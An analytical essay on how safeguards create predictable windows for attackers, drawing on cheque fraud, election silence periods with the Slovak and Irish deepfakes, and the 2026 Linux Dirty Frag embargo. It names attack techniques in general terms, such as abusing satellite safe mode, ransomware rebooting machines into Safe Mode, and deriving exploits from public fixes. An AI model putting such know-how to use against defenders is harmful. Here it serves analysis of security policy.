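# How Safeguards Create Exploitable Windows, with Examples from AI Deployment and Oversight

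## How a protective rule can give an attacker a window

A rule that protects people can also open a predictable gap for someone who wants to harm them. For example, the US Congress passed the Expedited Funds Availability Act in 1987 to stop banks from holding customers' deposits for too long. Banks must now release the money from a cashier's cheque by the next business day, and from most other cheques by the second, but it can take longer to discover that a cheque is counterfeit. So a fraudster sends someone a forged cashier's cheque under a pretext, such as a job as a mystery shopper or an overpayment for something sold online, and asks for part of the money back by wire. The bank credits the deposit on time and the victim sends the wire. Later the cheque comes back unpaid, and the bank tries to recover the money from the victim's account. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Responding to Counterfeit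 Instrument Scams and Mail-Related Check Fraud*, a Federal Reserve article, calls the interval a "window of opportunity".

Similar gaps occur in election law, the handling of software flaws and the oversight of AI systems, and three terms help compare them. A safeguard is a rule or technical measure meant to prevent or limit harm. An adversary is any person or AI system whose actions the safeguard is meant to stop and who can adapt to it. An exploitable window is a period or condition that a safeguard creates and outsiders can predict, in which an adversary meets less resistance than usual. The cheque deadline does not quite fit these definitions, because Congress aimed it at slow banks, not forgers. The forger is the adversary of an older safeguard, the bank's own waiting period, which the deadline shortens.

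### Three conditions

Most rules leave gaps, and most are of little use to anyone. A gap becomes an exploitable window if an adversary can predict it, if the rule binds defenders more tightly than attackers, and if it lasts long enough to use. The cheque deadline meets all three conditions. The release dates are in a public regulation, so a forger can predict them. Banks must obey the regulation, while the forger is already breaking the law. A wire transfer can leave the account well before the cheque is returned unpaid.

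If any one of the three is missing, the gap loses most of its value to an attacker. An inspector who visits on random days is absent most of the time, but nobody can plan around the absences. When a stock exchange halts trading in a share, a manipulator can't trade it either. An office burglar alarm usually gives whoever opens the door a short grace period to type in the code (25 seconds, in an example from the security consultant Winn Schwartau). Burglars know about the grace period, and it holds back only the alarm, but it leaves them little time to rob the office.

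### Five ways a rule opens a window

A protective rule helps an attacker most directly when it stops defenders from responding. Many countries restrict campaigning or election coverage just before a vote so that people can decide in peace. Anyone who publishes a lie during that period knows that the people best placed to rebut it may have to stay quiet. For example, a faked audio clip circulated in Slovakia during such a ban in 2023.

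Other rules let defenders act, but only after a delay. *Identifying Unintended Harms of Cybersecurity Countermeasures* (Chua, Parkin and colleagues) discusses dating sites that close fraudulent accounts when users report them. Some users file reports out of personal grievance, so human moderators have to review the reports. This protects honest people from malicious reports, but it also lets a swindler keep an account until a moderator reviews the report.

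A safeguard may also reach some people before others. A payment card with a chip generates a new code for each purchase, so a copied card is nearly useless at a terminal that reads chips. Copied cards still worked at terminals that read only the magnetic stripe, so fraud moved there. The European Central Bank's *Second report on card fraud* (2013) found that chips had shifted counterfeit fraud towards countries outside the Single Euro Payments Area, where chip cards were less common. By 2019 the window was narrowing. Counterfeit fraud had fallen at cash machines outside the area, which the central bank later linked to the spread of chips worldwide.

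In the United States, the card networks announced their timetable years ahead. From October 2015, a shop without a chip terminal was liable for counterfeit fraud on chip cards, but petrol stations had until October 2020. It is less clear that criminals exploited this gap much. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed notes that counterfeit cards may be more likely to be used at terminals without chip readers, but her national figures for debit cards are mixed. Between 2015 and 2021, counterfeit fraud on one type of payment network fell from 3.2 to 1.7 basis points (hundredths of a percent of the value spent in person). On the other type, it started at 9.0, dipped, and then rose again to 9.1.

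Thresholds work differently, because the window they open depends on a condition, such as the size of a transaction, and has no closing date. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set that figure in 1972, and people could avoid a report by splitting their cash into smaller amounts. In 1987 the Treasury required banks to add together all transactions in a single day that they know were made by or for the same person. Inflation has also narrowed the window, without anyone deciding that it should. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the US Congress's audit office, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 had it kept up with inflation.

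The Treasury is considering higher thresholds and may also take into account how long a bank has known a customer, the payments news site PYMNTS reported in *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). There is a decent case for raising the thresholds, since GAO found that law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4 percent of the reports in the Treasury's main search system from 2014 through 2023. But higher thresholds would also let larger sums go unreported without being split up.

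Finally, one safeguard can suspend another. A satellite that detects a fault in itself may enter safe mode, in which it turns towards the sun, saves power and waits for help from the ground. Designers want the rescue to succeed, so they sometimes relax the checks on incoming commands. SPARTA's *Exploit Reduced Protections During Safe-Mode* (2022), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, explains that authentication and limits on the rate and size of commands may differ from normal, and that the counters used to reject replayed messages may reset. Ground stations also change their schedules during a rescue, which gives an attacker some idea of when to transmit. The entry describes the technique but names no satellite attacked this way.

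Attackers have exploited such windows on ordinary computers. According to a 2023 advisory that the FBI published through IC3, its internet crime centre, the ransomware group Snatch reboots its victims' machines into Safe Mode, where few services run and the ransomware can get past antivirus software, and then encrypts the files. Snatch can open this window whenever it likes, which is as useful as being able to predict one, and probably more useful. SPARTA therefore advises designers to examine every automatic response to a fault and ask whether an adversary could provoke it and would gain from the result. It also advises them to keep authentication running in safe mode.

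### The timing condition

How long is long enough to use? Schwartau proposed a way to calculate it, called time-based security, and set it out in *Time-based security explained* (1998). A system is secure if

P > D + R

where P is the time an attacker needs to succeed, D is detection time (from the start of the attack until defenders notice it) and R is response time (from then until they stop it). In a short article for Times Higher Education, Schwartau drew the practical conclusion that defenders should work on detecting and responding faster, because they can measure those two times and usually cannot measure the strength of their walls.

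Schwartau illustrates the formula with a jewellery shop. A hammer breaks the window at once, so P is zero. Sensors detect the break-in within a second (D), and the police arrive two minutes later (R). The thieves therefore have D + R, or 121 seconds, which Schwartau calls the exposure time, and the owner must consider how much they can carry off in that time. For a computer network, Schwartau allows 10 seconds to detect an intruder, two minutes to alert someone, five minutes for that person to reach a keyboard and two minutes to fix the problem, a total of 9 minutes and 10 seconds. Schwartau admits that five minutes is optimistic if the person is at lunch or asleep.

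A protective rule can add a delay of its own between detection and response. Call it H, for hold:

P > D + H + R

Suppose a false video clip about a candidate takes 6 hours to spread widely, and the candidate's staff need 1 hour to notice it and 2 hours to publish a rebuttal. Without any rule, the rebuttal comes out after 3 hours, which is 3 hours before the clip has spread widely. If a rule forbids rebuttals for 48 hours and the ban begins just as the staff notice the clip, the rebuttal comes out after 51 hours (1 + 48 + 2), which is 45 hours after the clip has spread widely.

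Faster detection no longer helps. Even if the staff noticed the clip instantly and published an answer the moment the ban ended, they would be 42 hours late. A shorter ban would help. With these numbers, any ban of less than 3 hours leaves the protection intact. The window also opens and closes earlier than the ban. If a clip appears two hours before the ban starts, the staff can't answer it in time, because they need three hours. If it appears three hours before the ban ends, they can start publishing as soon as the ban lifts and finish within five hours of the clip's release. An adversary who works this out will aim for the 47-hour window.

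Some rules change the other side of the inequality. The cheque deadline shortens P by making the bank release the money to the forger sooner, without slowing the discovery of the forgery.

Real figures for the condition are hard to find. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, looked for them in a public database of data breaches. Of 1,795 incidents that involved hacking or malicious software, only 150 had an exact figure for how long the victim took to discover the breach, and the average was 198 days. Only five had an exact figure for how long the thieves took to get the data out. Four of those five also had an exact discovery time, and in all four the data was gone before anyone noticed. That fits Schwartau's pessimism about walls, but four incidents are very few, and the database covers only breaches that became public. The condition is more useful for seeing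 which of its times a rule changes than for predicting how an attack will end.

### Failures, gaps and bad incentives

A safeguard creates an exploitable window when, at some moment, the adversary would have met more resistance if the rule had not existed. The forged cheque is an example, because without the rule the bank could still have been holding the money. A spam filter that misses a well-made phishing email has simply failed, because the recipient would have been no better off without the filter.

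Some predictable gaps are not caused by safeguards. In February 2014 the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Rome hijacked the plane and took it to Geneva, where it landed at 6:02 in the morning. The Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not operate before 8 on weekdays. Farhang and Grossklags use the case to show how a slow response can undo early detection, since the co-pilot had announced the hijacking over the radio. Anybody could have planned around those hours, but the air force could operate around the clock without giving up any protection. Windows created by safeguards are awkward to fix because closing them means giving up some of the protection the safeguards provide.

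Other rules reward the wrong behaviour. If a town pays for every dead rat, some residents may start breeding rats. The payment encourages this at all times, even when no defender has gone quiet or slowed down, and the people who respond to it need not have been adversaries beforehand.

These examples are part of a wider group of side effects. Wolff (2016), in *Perverse Effects in Defense of Computer Systems*, argues that adding defences to a complex system can create new vulnerabilities, contrary to the common assumption that more defences are better. Chua and colleagues sort the unintended harms of security measures into seven kinds: displacement, insecure habits, extra costs, misuse, misclassification, amplification and the disruption of other measures. Exploitable windows fall mostly under displacement, misuse and disruption. For instance, the chip cards displaced fraud to other countries,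 and the satellite's safe mode disrupts the checks on commands.

### Comparing harm with the rule and without it

A rule can create a window and still be a good rule. In his conference talk *Following the Money*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2003) proposed five steps for judging any security measure: what it protects, what the risks are, how well it reduces them, what other risks it causes, and what it costs. He would then ask whether the trade-off is worth it. Chua and colleagues similarly say that a risk assessment may reasonably accept the harm a measure causes because of its benefits. They worry more about harms left out of the assessment because nobody thought of them.

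A rule with a window is worth having if the expected harm is lower with the rule than without it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that some kind of attack does 100 units of harm a year. A rule cuts that to 40, but attacks through its window add 30, so the total is 70 and the rule is worth having. Then adversaries learn the schedule, and the harm done through the window rises to 70, even though the rule hasn't changed. The total is now 110, and people would be better off without the rule. Estimates based on how adversaries behaved before the rule existed will therefore tend to overstate its benefit. The comparison should also include the same rule with a narrower window. If narrowing the window cuts the harm done through it from 30 to 5 and leaves the other 40 unchanged, the total is 45, which is better than either the original rule or no rule.

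Real figures are rarely so easy to compare. The US Federal Trade Commission received 13,616 complaints about fake-cheque scams in 2024, when the Federal Reserve processed nearly 3 billion commercial cheques. That is about five complaints per million cheques, but many victims presumably never complain, and there is no matching count of the harm that long holds on honest deposits would do today. American law has kept the deadline but made an exception to it. As Consumer Compliance Outlook explains, a bank may hold a cheque for longer if it has reasonable cause to believe that the cheque is uncollectible, and it must give the depositor its reason in writing. It may not base that belief on the type of cheque or the type of customer. The exception does little against a forgery unless a teller spots something wrong with it.

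## Election silence periods and last-minute deepfakes

Silence periods, the bans on campaigning or election coverage around a vote, let people decide in peace. They also make it harder for a last-minute claim to reach a large audience before anyone has had time to check it. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, in its *Consultation Document* (2024), also lists fairness between voters as an aim, so that people who vote early in the day have the same information as people who vote late.

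Election silence rules differ by country in whom they bind and what they forbid. Of the 31 jurisdictions that the regulator compared, ten had no silence period and five banned only opinion polls. Slovakia had one of the strictest rules, a 48-hour ban on a wide range of election information. British broadcasters may not discuss election issues while polling stations are open. Very few countries try to impose silence on social media, and the regulator found low compliance and weak enforcement in those that do. In practice, silence periods restrict broadcasters, and sometimes newspapers and candidates, much more than anonymous accounts.

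American judges noticed the problem long before deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio, usually made with AI). Alabama once made it a crime to campaign on election day, and the state's supreme court defended the law as protection against last-minute charges that nobody could answer in time. The US Supreme Court struck it down in *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), a case that Coimisiún na Meán reviewed. The justices pointed out that people could still make charges until the last minute of the day before, and that the law then punished anyone who answered those charges on election day, "the only time they can be effectively answered".

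### The fake recording in Slovakia

Slovakia held a parliamentary election on Saturday 30 September 2023. On Thursday morning, as the 48-hour moratorium began, someone made a short video with still photographs of Michal Šimečka and Monika Tódová, an investigative reporter at the news outlet Denník N. Šimečka led Progressive Slovakia, a liberal, pro-European party and the main rival of Robert Fico's party, Smer. Over the photographs, two AI-generated voices held a fabricated conversation about buying votes in Roma settlements and how Tódová would get her reward.

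The press freedom organisation IPI and the German newspaper taz reconstructed the day from interviews and online records. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, traced how the clip spread. Together they give this sequence:

| Time on 28 September | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:04 | Someone creates the video file, according to its metadata |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, posts it on his Telegram channel |
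| 15:05 | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on Facebook |
| About 15:20 | A Facebook user sends Tódová a link |
| 15:45 | Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP start examining it |
| 15:58 | Denník N posts that the video is a hoax |
| 16:41 | The police warn of manipulated recordings |
| 21:51 | AFP publishes its analysis, and Facebook labels the video as false |

Harabin and Marček both held pro-Kremlin views. Harabin had forwarded the clip from a hidden account called "Gabika Ha", and the clip has not been traced further back. He told Kőváry Sólymos that he didn't remember sharing anything like it. The clip got about 13,000 views on his channel and about 50,000 through Marček's posts. An AFP fact-checker put the total at more than 100,000, in a country with about 3.5 million Facebook users. On the same day, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the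 United States of using bribery and intimidation to help Progressive Slovakia win. Daniel Milo, who ran the Slovak interior ministry's centre for combating hybrid threats, saw similarities between the accusation and the clip but could not prove a connection.

Meta, which owns Facebook, had rules that were of limited help because its policy on manipulated media then covered altered video but not altered audio, and this clip was fake audio over still pictures. Platforms blocked or deleted some copies after the Slovak media regulator alerted them, but Marček's post was still up in November. This gap in Meta's policy came from a narrow definition that applied all year, so it was separate from the window that the moratorium created, though it may have made that window easier to exploit.

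The moratorium did not silence the victims completely. According to IPI, it barred the media from reporting on the election and politicians from commenting publicly. Even so, Šimečka dismissed the recording as "colossal, blatant stupidity", and Denník N published its denial less than four hours after Harabin's post. The clip had been public for three and a quarter hours before Tódová heard of it, and Denník N responded 38 minutes later. The Slovak ban restricted the news reports and interviews that would normally carry a denial to people who don't read Denník N, though nobody knows how much coverage it prevented.

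### Did the clip decide the election?

Smer won with 22.9 percent of the vote, and Šimečka's party, Progressive Slovakia, came second with just under 18 percent. Exit polls had put it ahead, so some commentators wondered whether a deepfake had swung an election for the first time. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) give several reasons to doubt this in *Beyond the deepfake hype*.

The exit polls probably understated Fico's support, because his supporters tended to distrust pollsters and were less willing to talk to them. The gap between the exit polls and the count also cannot measure the effect of the clip. People answered the polls on the Saturday, two days after the clip had started to spread, so any voters it had persuaded were already voting accordingly.

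De Nadal and Jančárik also describe a country where claims like those in the clip were already familiar. Pro-Kremlin websites and social media accounts had been active since at least 2010, and had already cast doubt on the Slovak elections of 2019 and 2020. Before the 2023 election, only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. People with such views are quick to believe a recording about vote-buying, but many of those who believed this one had probably already given up on Šimečka's party.

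The recorded views may understate how many people heard the clip, because it also travelled through Telegram groups and chain emails, where researchers can't easily count listeners. De Nadal and Jančárik doubt that online misinformation reaches too few people to matter, and they note that politicians themselves shared the clip. Still, a little over 100,000 views is a small audience to explain a five-point lead. The claim that the clip decided the election is unproven and looks unlikely.

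The window existed whatever the answer is. Anyone could find out in advance when the moratorium would begin. It restrained newsrooms and candidates but did not stop the two politicians who did most to spread the clip. It also lasted 48 hours, which was long enough for a fake to do damage. Ján Hargaš, who dealt with disinformation for Progressive Slovakia, told IPI and taz that the damage happens within hours and the reaction takes days.

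It is harder to say whether the forger chose the date because of the moratorium. The file dates from that morning, which would fit such a plan, but the last days of a campaign also attract forgers in countries without a silence period. In January 2024 a prosecutor declined to open an investigation, so the motive may never be known.

### Leaks timed to the start of the silence

Real material can exploit a silence period too. In 2017 someone leaked Emmanuel Macron's emails minutes before the French silence period began, ahead of the presidential run-off on 7 May, which he won. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, concluded in its *Response to Consultation and Decision Paper* (2024) that the timing appeared calculated to damage Macron's campaign. Someone who leaks just before the deadline gets the story out while everyone may still publish it, and the ban then mostly restricts the reply.

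Ireland had a similar case in March 2024, when it held two referendums about the family and care. The silence period began at 2 pm on the day before the vote, and just afterwards a website published leaked legal advice from the Attorney General to the government. The advice was genuine, but voters and other news outlets had little time to confirm that or work out what it meant for the referendums. Radio and television stations could not discuss it. The regulator found no evidence on whether the leak affected the result.

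### Ireland's review

Irish regulators had applied the broadcast moratorium for more than 30 years. It lasted 32 hours, until the polls closed, usually at 10 pm on voting day. It covered only radio and television, so newspapers and websites were free to publish, although the public broadcaster RTÉ chose to follow the rule on its website. Broadcasters were supposed to avoid even breaking news if they believed it was likely to influence voters, and to take particular care when reviewing the morning's papers.

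In July 2024 Ireland's Electoral Commission, An Coimisiún Toghcháin (2024), reviewed the March referendums and called the rules "anomalous and open to potential exploitation". It recommended removing them before the next vote. The media regulator opened a public consultation in August with five options:

- keep the moratorium as it was;
- make it longer or shorter;
- limit it to certain kinds of coverage, such as opinion polls;
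- replace it with a duty on broadcasters to take particular care;
- abolish it and rely on the ordinary rules about fairness and impartiality.

The regulator had no legal power to extend the ban to newspapers and online media, and it thought France's experience with social media showed that doing so would be impractical anyway.

The polling company Ipsos B&A interviewed about 1,000 adults for the regulator in June 2024, just after local and European elections. Of these, 52 percent thought the moratorium ineffective and 40 percent thought it effective. But only 32 percent wanted to remove it, while 41 percent wanted to keep it unchanged and 23 percent wanted to keep it only during polling hours. Among those who wanted to keep some form of it, the most common reason was that people had already made up their minds before it started, which suggests mainly that the moratorium does no harm.

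Quite a few voters decide late. In surveys that Coimisiún na Meán cites, 28 percent of voters in one of the March referendums and 30 percent in the other decided on the day of the vote or the day before. In the European election in June, 28 percent decided on the day. The regulator inferred that nearly 30 percent of referendum voters had decided during the moratorium, which is probably a slight overestimate because the moratorium didn't start until the afternoon of the day before. Late deciders matter to both sides of the argument because they can be swayed by a last-minute falsehood or a last-minute correction.

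Coimisiún na Meán announced its decision on 1 November 2024. It reasoned that keeping last-minute stories off the air limited how many people a falsehood could reach, but also prevented broadcasters from rebutting falsehoods already spreading online. It argued that the benefit of letting broadcasters correct a falsehood was greater than the risk that they would spread one, because they are relatively trusted, their editors check stories, and their reports also circulate online. It also thought the moratorium could no longer give voters a quiet period for reflection because so much news reached them online.

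The regulator therefore abolished the ban and chose the duty of care. During what it calls the critical election period, broadcasters must take special care with information that they believe, or ought reasonably to believe, has been circulated to mislead people or cause harm. This includes true information released at a time chosen to exaggerate its importance. Broadcasters must also wait until the polls close to report exit polls or opinion polls. The new guidelines took effect immediately, in time for that year's general election.

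For the timing condition, the repeal removes the enforced delay between noticing a falsehood and answering it. It does not speed up the checking, and a nervous editor may still decide to say nothing. The regulator had acknowledged in August that a duty based on judgement could be harder to comply with and enforce than a plain ban. All seven broadcasters that responded to the consultation wanted the moratorium abolished. They had a commercial interest in abolition because their online competitors never had to observe the moratorium, but that doesn't make the argument about rebuttals wrong.

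### The deepfake of Catherine Connolly

Less than a year later, on the evening of Tuesday 21 October 2025, a deepfake news bulletin began to circulate three days before Ireland's presidential election. In it, Catherine Connolly, the leading candidate, appeared to announce that she was withdrawing. A fake RTÉ correspondent then said that Friday's election was cancelled and that Connolly's rival Heather Humphreys would win automatically. The Facebook account that posted the video was named RTÉ News AI.

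Art O'Leary, the head of the Irish Electoral Commission, later told a parliamentary committee that his office had caught the video "within minutes", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. The commission asked the platforms for an urgent review. The video stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours, The Irish Times reported, and Meta removed the account on the Wednesday, after the Irish Independent contacted the company. The Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* reported that people could still watch the video on X after that. The commission could not order X to remove it because the commission's legal powers had not yet come into force.

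Most of the delay before the first denial in Slovakia was detection time, whereas in Ireland detection was almost immediate and nearly all the delay before removal was response time. Connolly could deny the video without waiting for the platforms. In a statement on the Wednesday, she called it a fabrication and said, "I am absolutely still a candidate for President of Ireland."

Reported view counts for the video differ. The Irish Times reported almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares before Facebook removed it. The Journal's *Connolly slams 'malicious' AI-generated deepfake claiming she dropped out of Presidential race* put its Facebook views at more than 160,000. The larger number probably includes views of other fake bulletins from the same account, since The Irish Post reported nearly 200,000 views for several videos combined.

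Connolly won the election. She had led Humphreys by 38 percent to 20 in a poll published the week before, so her win is weak evidence about what a similar video would do in a close race.

Under Ireland's old rule, the moratorium would have begun at 2 pm on Thursday 23 October, the day after Meta removed the account. Broadcasters would have been free to debunk the video even without the repeal, so the episode is not a test of that reform.

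The episode is more useful as a measure of how long removal can take, even when officials notice a fake at once and have an agreed channel to the platforms. If someone had posted the same video as the polls opened, the 12 hours it took to remove would have covered most of voting day, and a quick denial on radio and television would have been very important. The old moratorium might have allowed part of that denial, because it let broadcasters report uncontroversial facts about the poll, such as opening hours. They could presumably have said that the vote was going ahead. An invented scandal about Connolly would have been much harder to correct under that exception.

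### Faster warnings in 2026

British officials have concentrated on detection. Before the elections of 7 May 2026, the UK's Electoral Commission launched a pilot that searched online content for deepfakes of candidates and fakes about the voting process. A human analyst reviewed each possible deepfake before the commission acted. The commission could then refer the case to the police or ask platforms to remove the content, but it did not remove content itself.

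The UK Electoral Commission's deepfake-detection software analysed about three million posts and flagged 147, its chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, said in October (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*). Reviewers judged ten of them seriously misleading, and the commission referred those to social media companies or the police. Rangarajan said they had little effect. The figures don't include deepfakes that the software missed. In a survey reported by Lepper (2026) in *Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates*, 30 percent of voters had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated item about a candidate or politician before the May council elections. That category is much broader than the ten seriously misleading posts and may include many harmless jokes.

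The commission now plans to notify candidates of significant deepfakes within three hours of posting. Rangarajan chose three hours because that is roughly how long a fake takes to go viral. But a candidate notified at the three-hour mark would have no time to prepare an answer before the fake had spread, so warnings would have to arrive well before then to prevent much of the harm. In Slovakia, a warning exactly three hours after Harabin's post would have reached Tódová only about 15 minutes before the link from a Facebook user did.

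If a fake appeared on polling day, the notice would also arrive while Britain's own silence rule was in force. The candidate could publish a denial online, but broadcasters could not discuss election issues until the polls closed.

Laws against the fakes themselves are less advanced. The British government has rejected calls to ban deepfakes of politicians, arguing that there is no reliable way to tell what is real online (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*). Since 27 June 2026, Welsh ministers have had a duty to make rules against false or misleading statements of fact intended to affect who wins seats in the Welsh parliament. The law leaves the main choices to a future order (Barajas-Servin, 2026, *When Electoral Lies Become Justiciable*).

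Such laws may deter some people, but they would rarely stop a clip in time. Rangarajan said finding the people responsible typically takes weeks or months, when it is possible at all. *Deepfakes Are Dominating Global Elections, and Regulation Is Playing Catch-Up* (Badgi, 2026) likewise finds that governments struggle to enforce their rules before misleading content reaches voters.

### The case for keeping silence periods

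The case for a silence period is strongest for claims that nobody can settle before the polls close. A candidate can use one sentence to deny having withdrawn from a race, but leaked legal advice may be genuine and still mislead people who have only an evening to digest it. If broadcasters had spent the eve of the Irish referendums discussing the leak, they might have spread more confusion than they cleared up. Silence also keeps broadcasters from spreading an online rumour to people who would otherwise never hear it. In the Irish survey, 58 percent of people aged 55 and over named radio or television as their most important source of election information.

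The argument is even stronger during polling hours. A correction broadcast at six in the evening doesn't help someone who heard the false story at breakfast and voted on the way to work. A ban that covers only those hours, as in Britain, protects equality between voters and allows rebuttals the day before.

Governments can also narrow what the ban covers. Australia bans paid election advertisements on radio and television from the end of the Wednesday before a Saturday vote, but journalists can keep reporting. Parliamentary reviews have repeatedly criticised even this rule, because it doesn't cover online media and many Australians vote before it begins.

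Another option is to exempt corrections from the silence period. Broadcasters could report a denial of an allegation that was already circulating, but they could not introduce a new one. Rebuttals could then air almost immediately, while new rumours would stay off the air. But a broadcaster can't report a denial without mentioning the allegation, and a campaign could present an attack on its opponent as a correction. Editors would have to tell genuine corrections from disguised attacks within hours. Ireland, which has no ban, now expects much the same judgement from its broadcasters.

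## Secrecy periods for software flaws: the Linux case of May 2026

Software developers also keep security flaws secret on purpose. If researchers announced every flaw on the day they found it, attackers would learn of it before anyone could fix it. Most researchers therefore practise coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately to the developers and give them a fixed time, often 90 days, to release a patch (a change that fixes the flaw) before the details become public. An embargo is the agreed period in which only a closed group knows about the flaw.

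Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, describes an embargo as a temporary head start for defenders, who use it to write, test and package the fix. The company prefers embargoes of less than 30 days. If the secret gets out early, Red Hat immediately publishes what it knows so that customers are at least aware of the risk.

An embargo depends on the assumptions that few other people will find the same flaw in the meantime and that the closed group can keep a secret. If either assumption is wrong, an attacker may know about the flaw while the people who run the software do not, and the embargo stops anyone from warning them.

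### A public fix with a secret purpose

Secrecy periods for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, depend on a third assumption because the kernel's developers work in the open. Most people get the kernel and its updates from a distribution, such as Ubuntu, Debian or Red Hat's. Someone who finds a serious flaw in the kernel therefore deals with two private groups. The kernel's security team and the maintainers of the affected code produce the fix. The distributions learn of the flaw through a private mailing list, linux-distros, so that they can prepare updates.

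Fixes for the networking code are reviewed on a public mailing list, usually before the distributions hear about them. The blogger Jeff Kaufman, in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026), calls the thinking behind this the "bugs are bugs" culture. Developers fix every bug quickly, without saying which fixes matter for security, and expect that nobody will notice those fixes among so many changes.

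The distributions' list normally treats a flaw as public once its fix is in a public repository. In May 2022, Solar Designer announced an exception for kernel flaws that the kernel's security team was handling or had just handled (*linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel*, 2022). So a kernel flaw can be under embargo while anyone can read the fix.

The two groups also count time differently. The distributions' list allows an embargo of up to 14 days, starting with the first message to the list, whether or not a fix exists. The kernel's security team allows 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, starting when a fix is ready. The Linux kernel documentation page *Security bugs* therefore strongly recommends that researchers not contact the distributions until the maintainers have accepted a fix. The 14-day limit stops vendors from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely, and the recommendation keeps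 those 14 days from running out before a fix is ready. Together, they can leave the distributions uninformed while developers discuss the fix in public.

### The Dirty Frag timeline

That happened in the spring of 2026 with a pair of flaws that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim named Dirty Frag. Used together, they let anyone with an ordinary account on most Linux systems take full administrative control. The flaws were in two networking components, ESP and RxRPC. The dates below come mostly from *Dirty Frag*, by Laovakul and Pawanawiwat (2026) of the security firm Reconix. The two exact times come from the log of reports to the distributions' list kept by Openwall (2026), the project that hosts the list.

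| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April | Kim reports the RxRPC flaw privately to the kernel's security team and posts a patch on the public networking list |
| 30 April | Kim does the same for the ESP flaw; nine hours after his report, Kuan-Ting Chen independently reports it too |
| 4 May | Chen posts a different fix for the ESP flaw, which the maintainers later adopt |
| 7 May | The maintainers merge Chen's fix into the public networking code |
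| 7 May, 15:01 UTC | Kim informs the distributions under a five-day embargo |
| 7 May | A third party publishes an exploit (a working method of attack) for the ESP flaw |
| 7 May, 18:59 UTC | Kim publishes a full account of both flaws, with his own exploit |
| 8 May | The ESP fix reaches the main version of the kernel |

The embargo lasted just under four hours. Kim and the maintainers had agreed that he would publish everything if somebody else released an exploit, because they thought one reliable account would help defenders more than second-hand summaries.

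Few distributions had patches ready. AlmaLinux released updated kernels the same day. By 8 May Ubuntu had also published patches and mitigations, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag*, while SUSE, Debian, Fedora and Amazon Linux were still working on theirs. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Dirty Frag*, confirmed that day that the ESP flaw had been fixed, but the RxRPC flaw had no fix in the kernel. Administrators could protect their systems by switching off the affected components, though this also disabled some encrypted network connections.

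On 11 May, the day before the embargo had been due to end, Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) added a warning from Microsoft about limited attacks that might involve either Dirty Frag or an earlier flaw, Copy Fail. So attackers were probably using flaws of this type before many users had a complete fix, but it isn't certain that any used Dirty Frag.

The broken embargo drew most of the attention, but the longer window came before it, when Kim's patches were on a public list for a week before any distribution received a warning. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat note that messages on the list named the vulnerable parts of the code and described the problem, because reviewers needed to know what they were checking. In their view, anyone reading the list could already learn about the flaw, so the embargo protected only Kim's exploit. An attacker could have predicted this window because the kernel's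 procedures are public, but there are no known attacks from that week, and perhaps nobody used the window.

The repairs also took longer than the planned five days. The adopted ESP fix accidentally made a third flaw, Fragnesia, reachable, according to an analysis by Kim that Solar Designer forwarded in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (2026). On 21 May Kim announced in *Linux kernel* (2026) that the maintainers had merged a patch for the other publicly known variants.

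### Where the third party's exploit came from

Early reports left it unclear how the third party knew about the flaw. The Record quoted Kim as saying that an unrelated third party had "independently published the exploit", and it reported that nobody knew who the third party was. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* suggested in its headline that two people had discovered the same flaw separately.

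The third party, a developer who goes by SiCk, had explained how the exploit came about on the evening of 7 May, in a post to oss-security, the public counterpart of the distributions' list (SiCk (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*). The ESP fix had appeared in the public code, and the security developer Brad Spengler had said publicly that it resembled Copy Fail. SiCk read the fix, worked out what it repaired and built an exploit. SiCk had no contact with anyone under the embargo and did not know one existed. SiCk told iTnews that they had used no AI, and added, "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into".

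Sam James (2026), a developer at the Gentoo distribution, thanked SiCk in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* for correcting the record, and thought the case showed how quickly people now get from a fix to an exploit. SiCk's account is detailed and fits the public record. It also fits Kim's wording, because SiCk was independent of the closed group, though not of the fix that came out of Kim's and Chen's reports. But SiCk said that theirs was "at least one" of the exploits in circulation, so another could have had a different origin.

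The closed group therefore seems to have kept the secret for the few hours it was asked to. The assumption peculiar to Linux, that nobody would see what the public fix was for, was the one that failed.

### Copy Fail, a week earlier

The distributions had even less warning of Copy Fail. The security firm Theori found it with the help of its own AI tools. Openwall's log has no entry for it, which means nobody reported it to the distributions' private list before an exploit was public on 29 April. Two days later CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added Copy Fail to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be using. Kim saw at once that the fixes for Copy Fail were insufficient, and he then reported Dirty Frag.

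In practice, neither flaw came with useful advance notice, because four hours is too short for most distributions to build and check a kernel. The two cases therefore show only what happens without such notice, and cannot be used to test whether it helps.

### How AI weakens an embargo

SiCk needed no AI, and people were reading security fixes for clues long before language models existed. AI makes an embargo less reliable because it helps other people find the same flaw sooner and helps outsiders recognise a quiet fix more easily.

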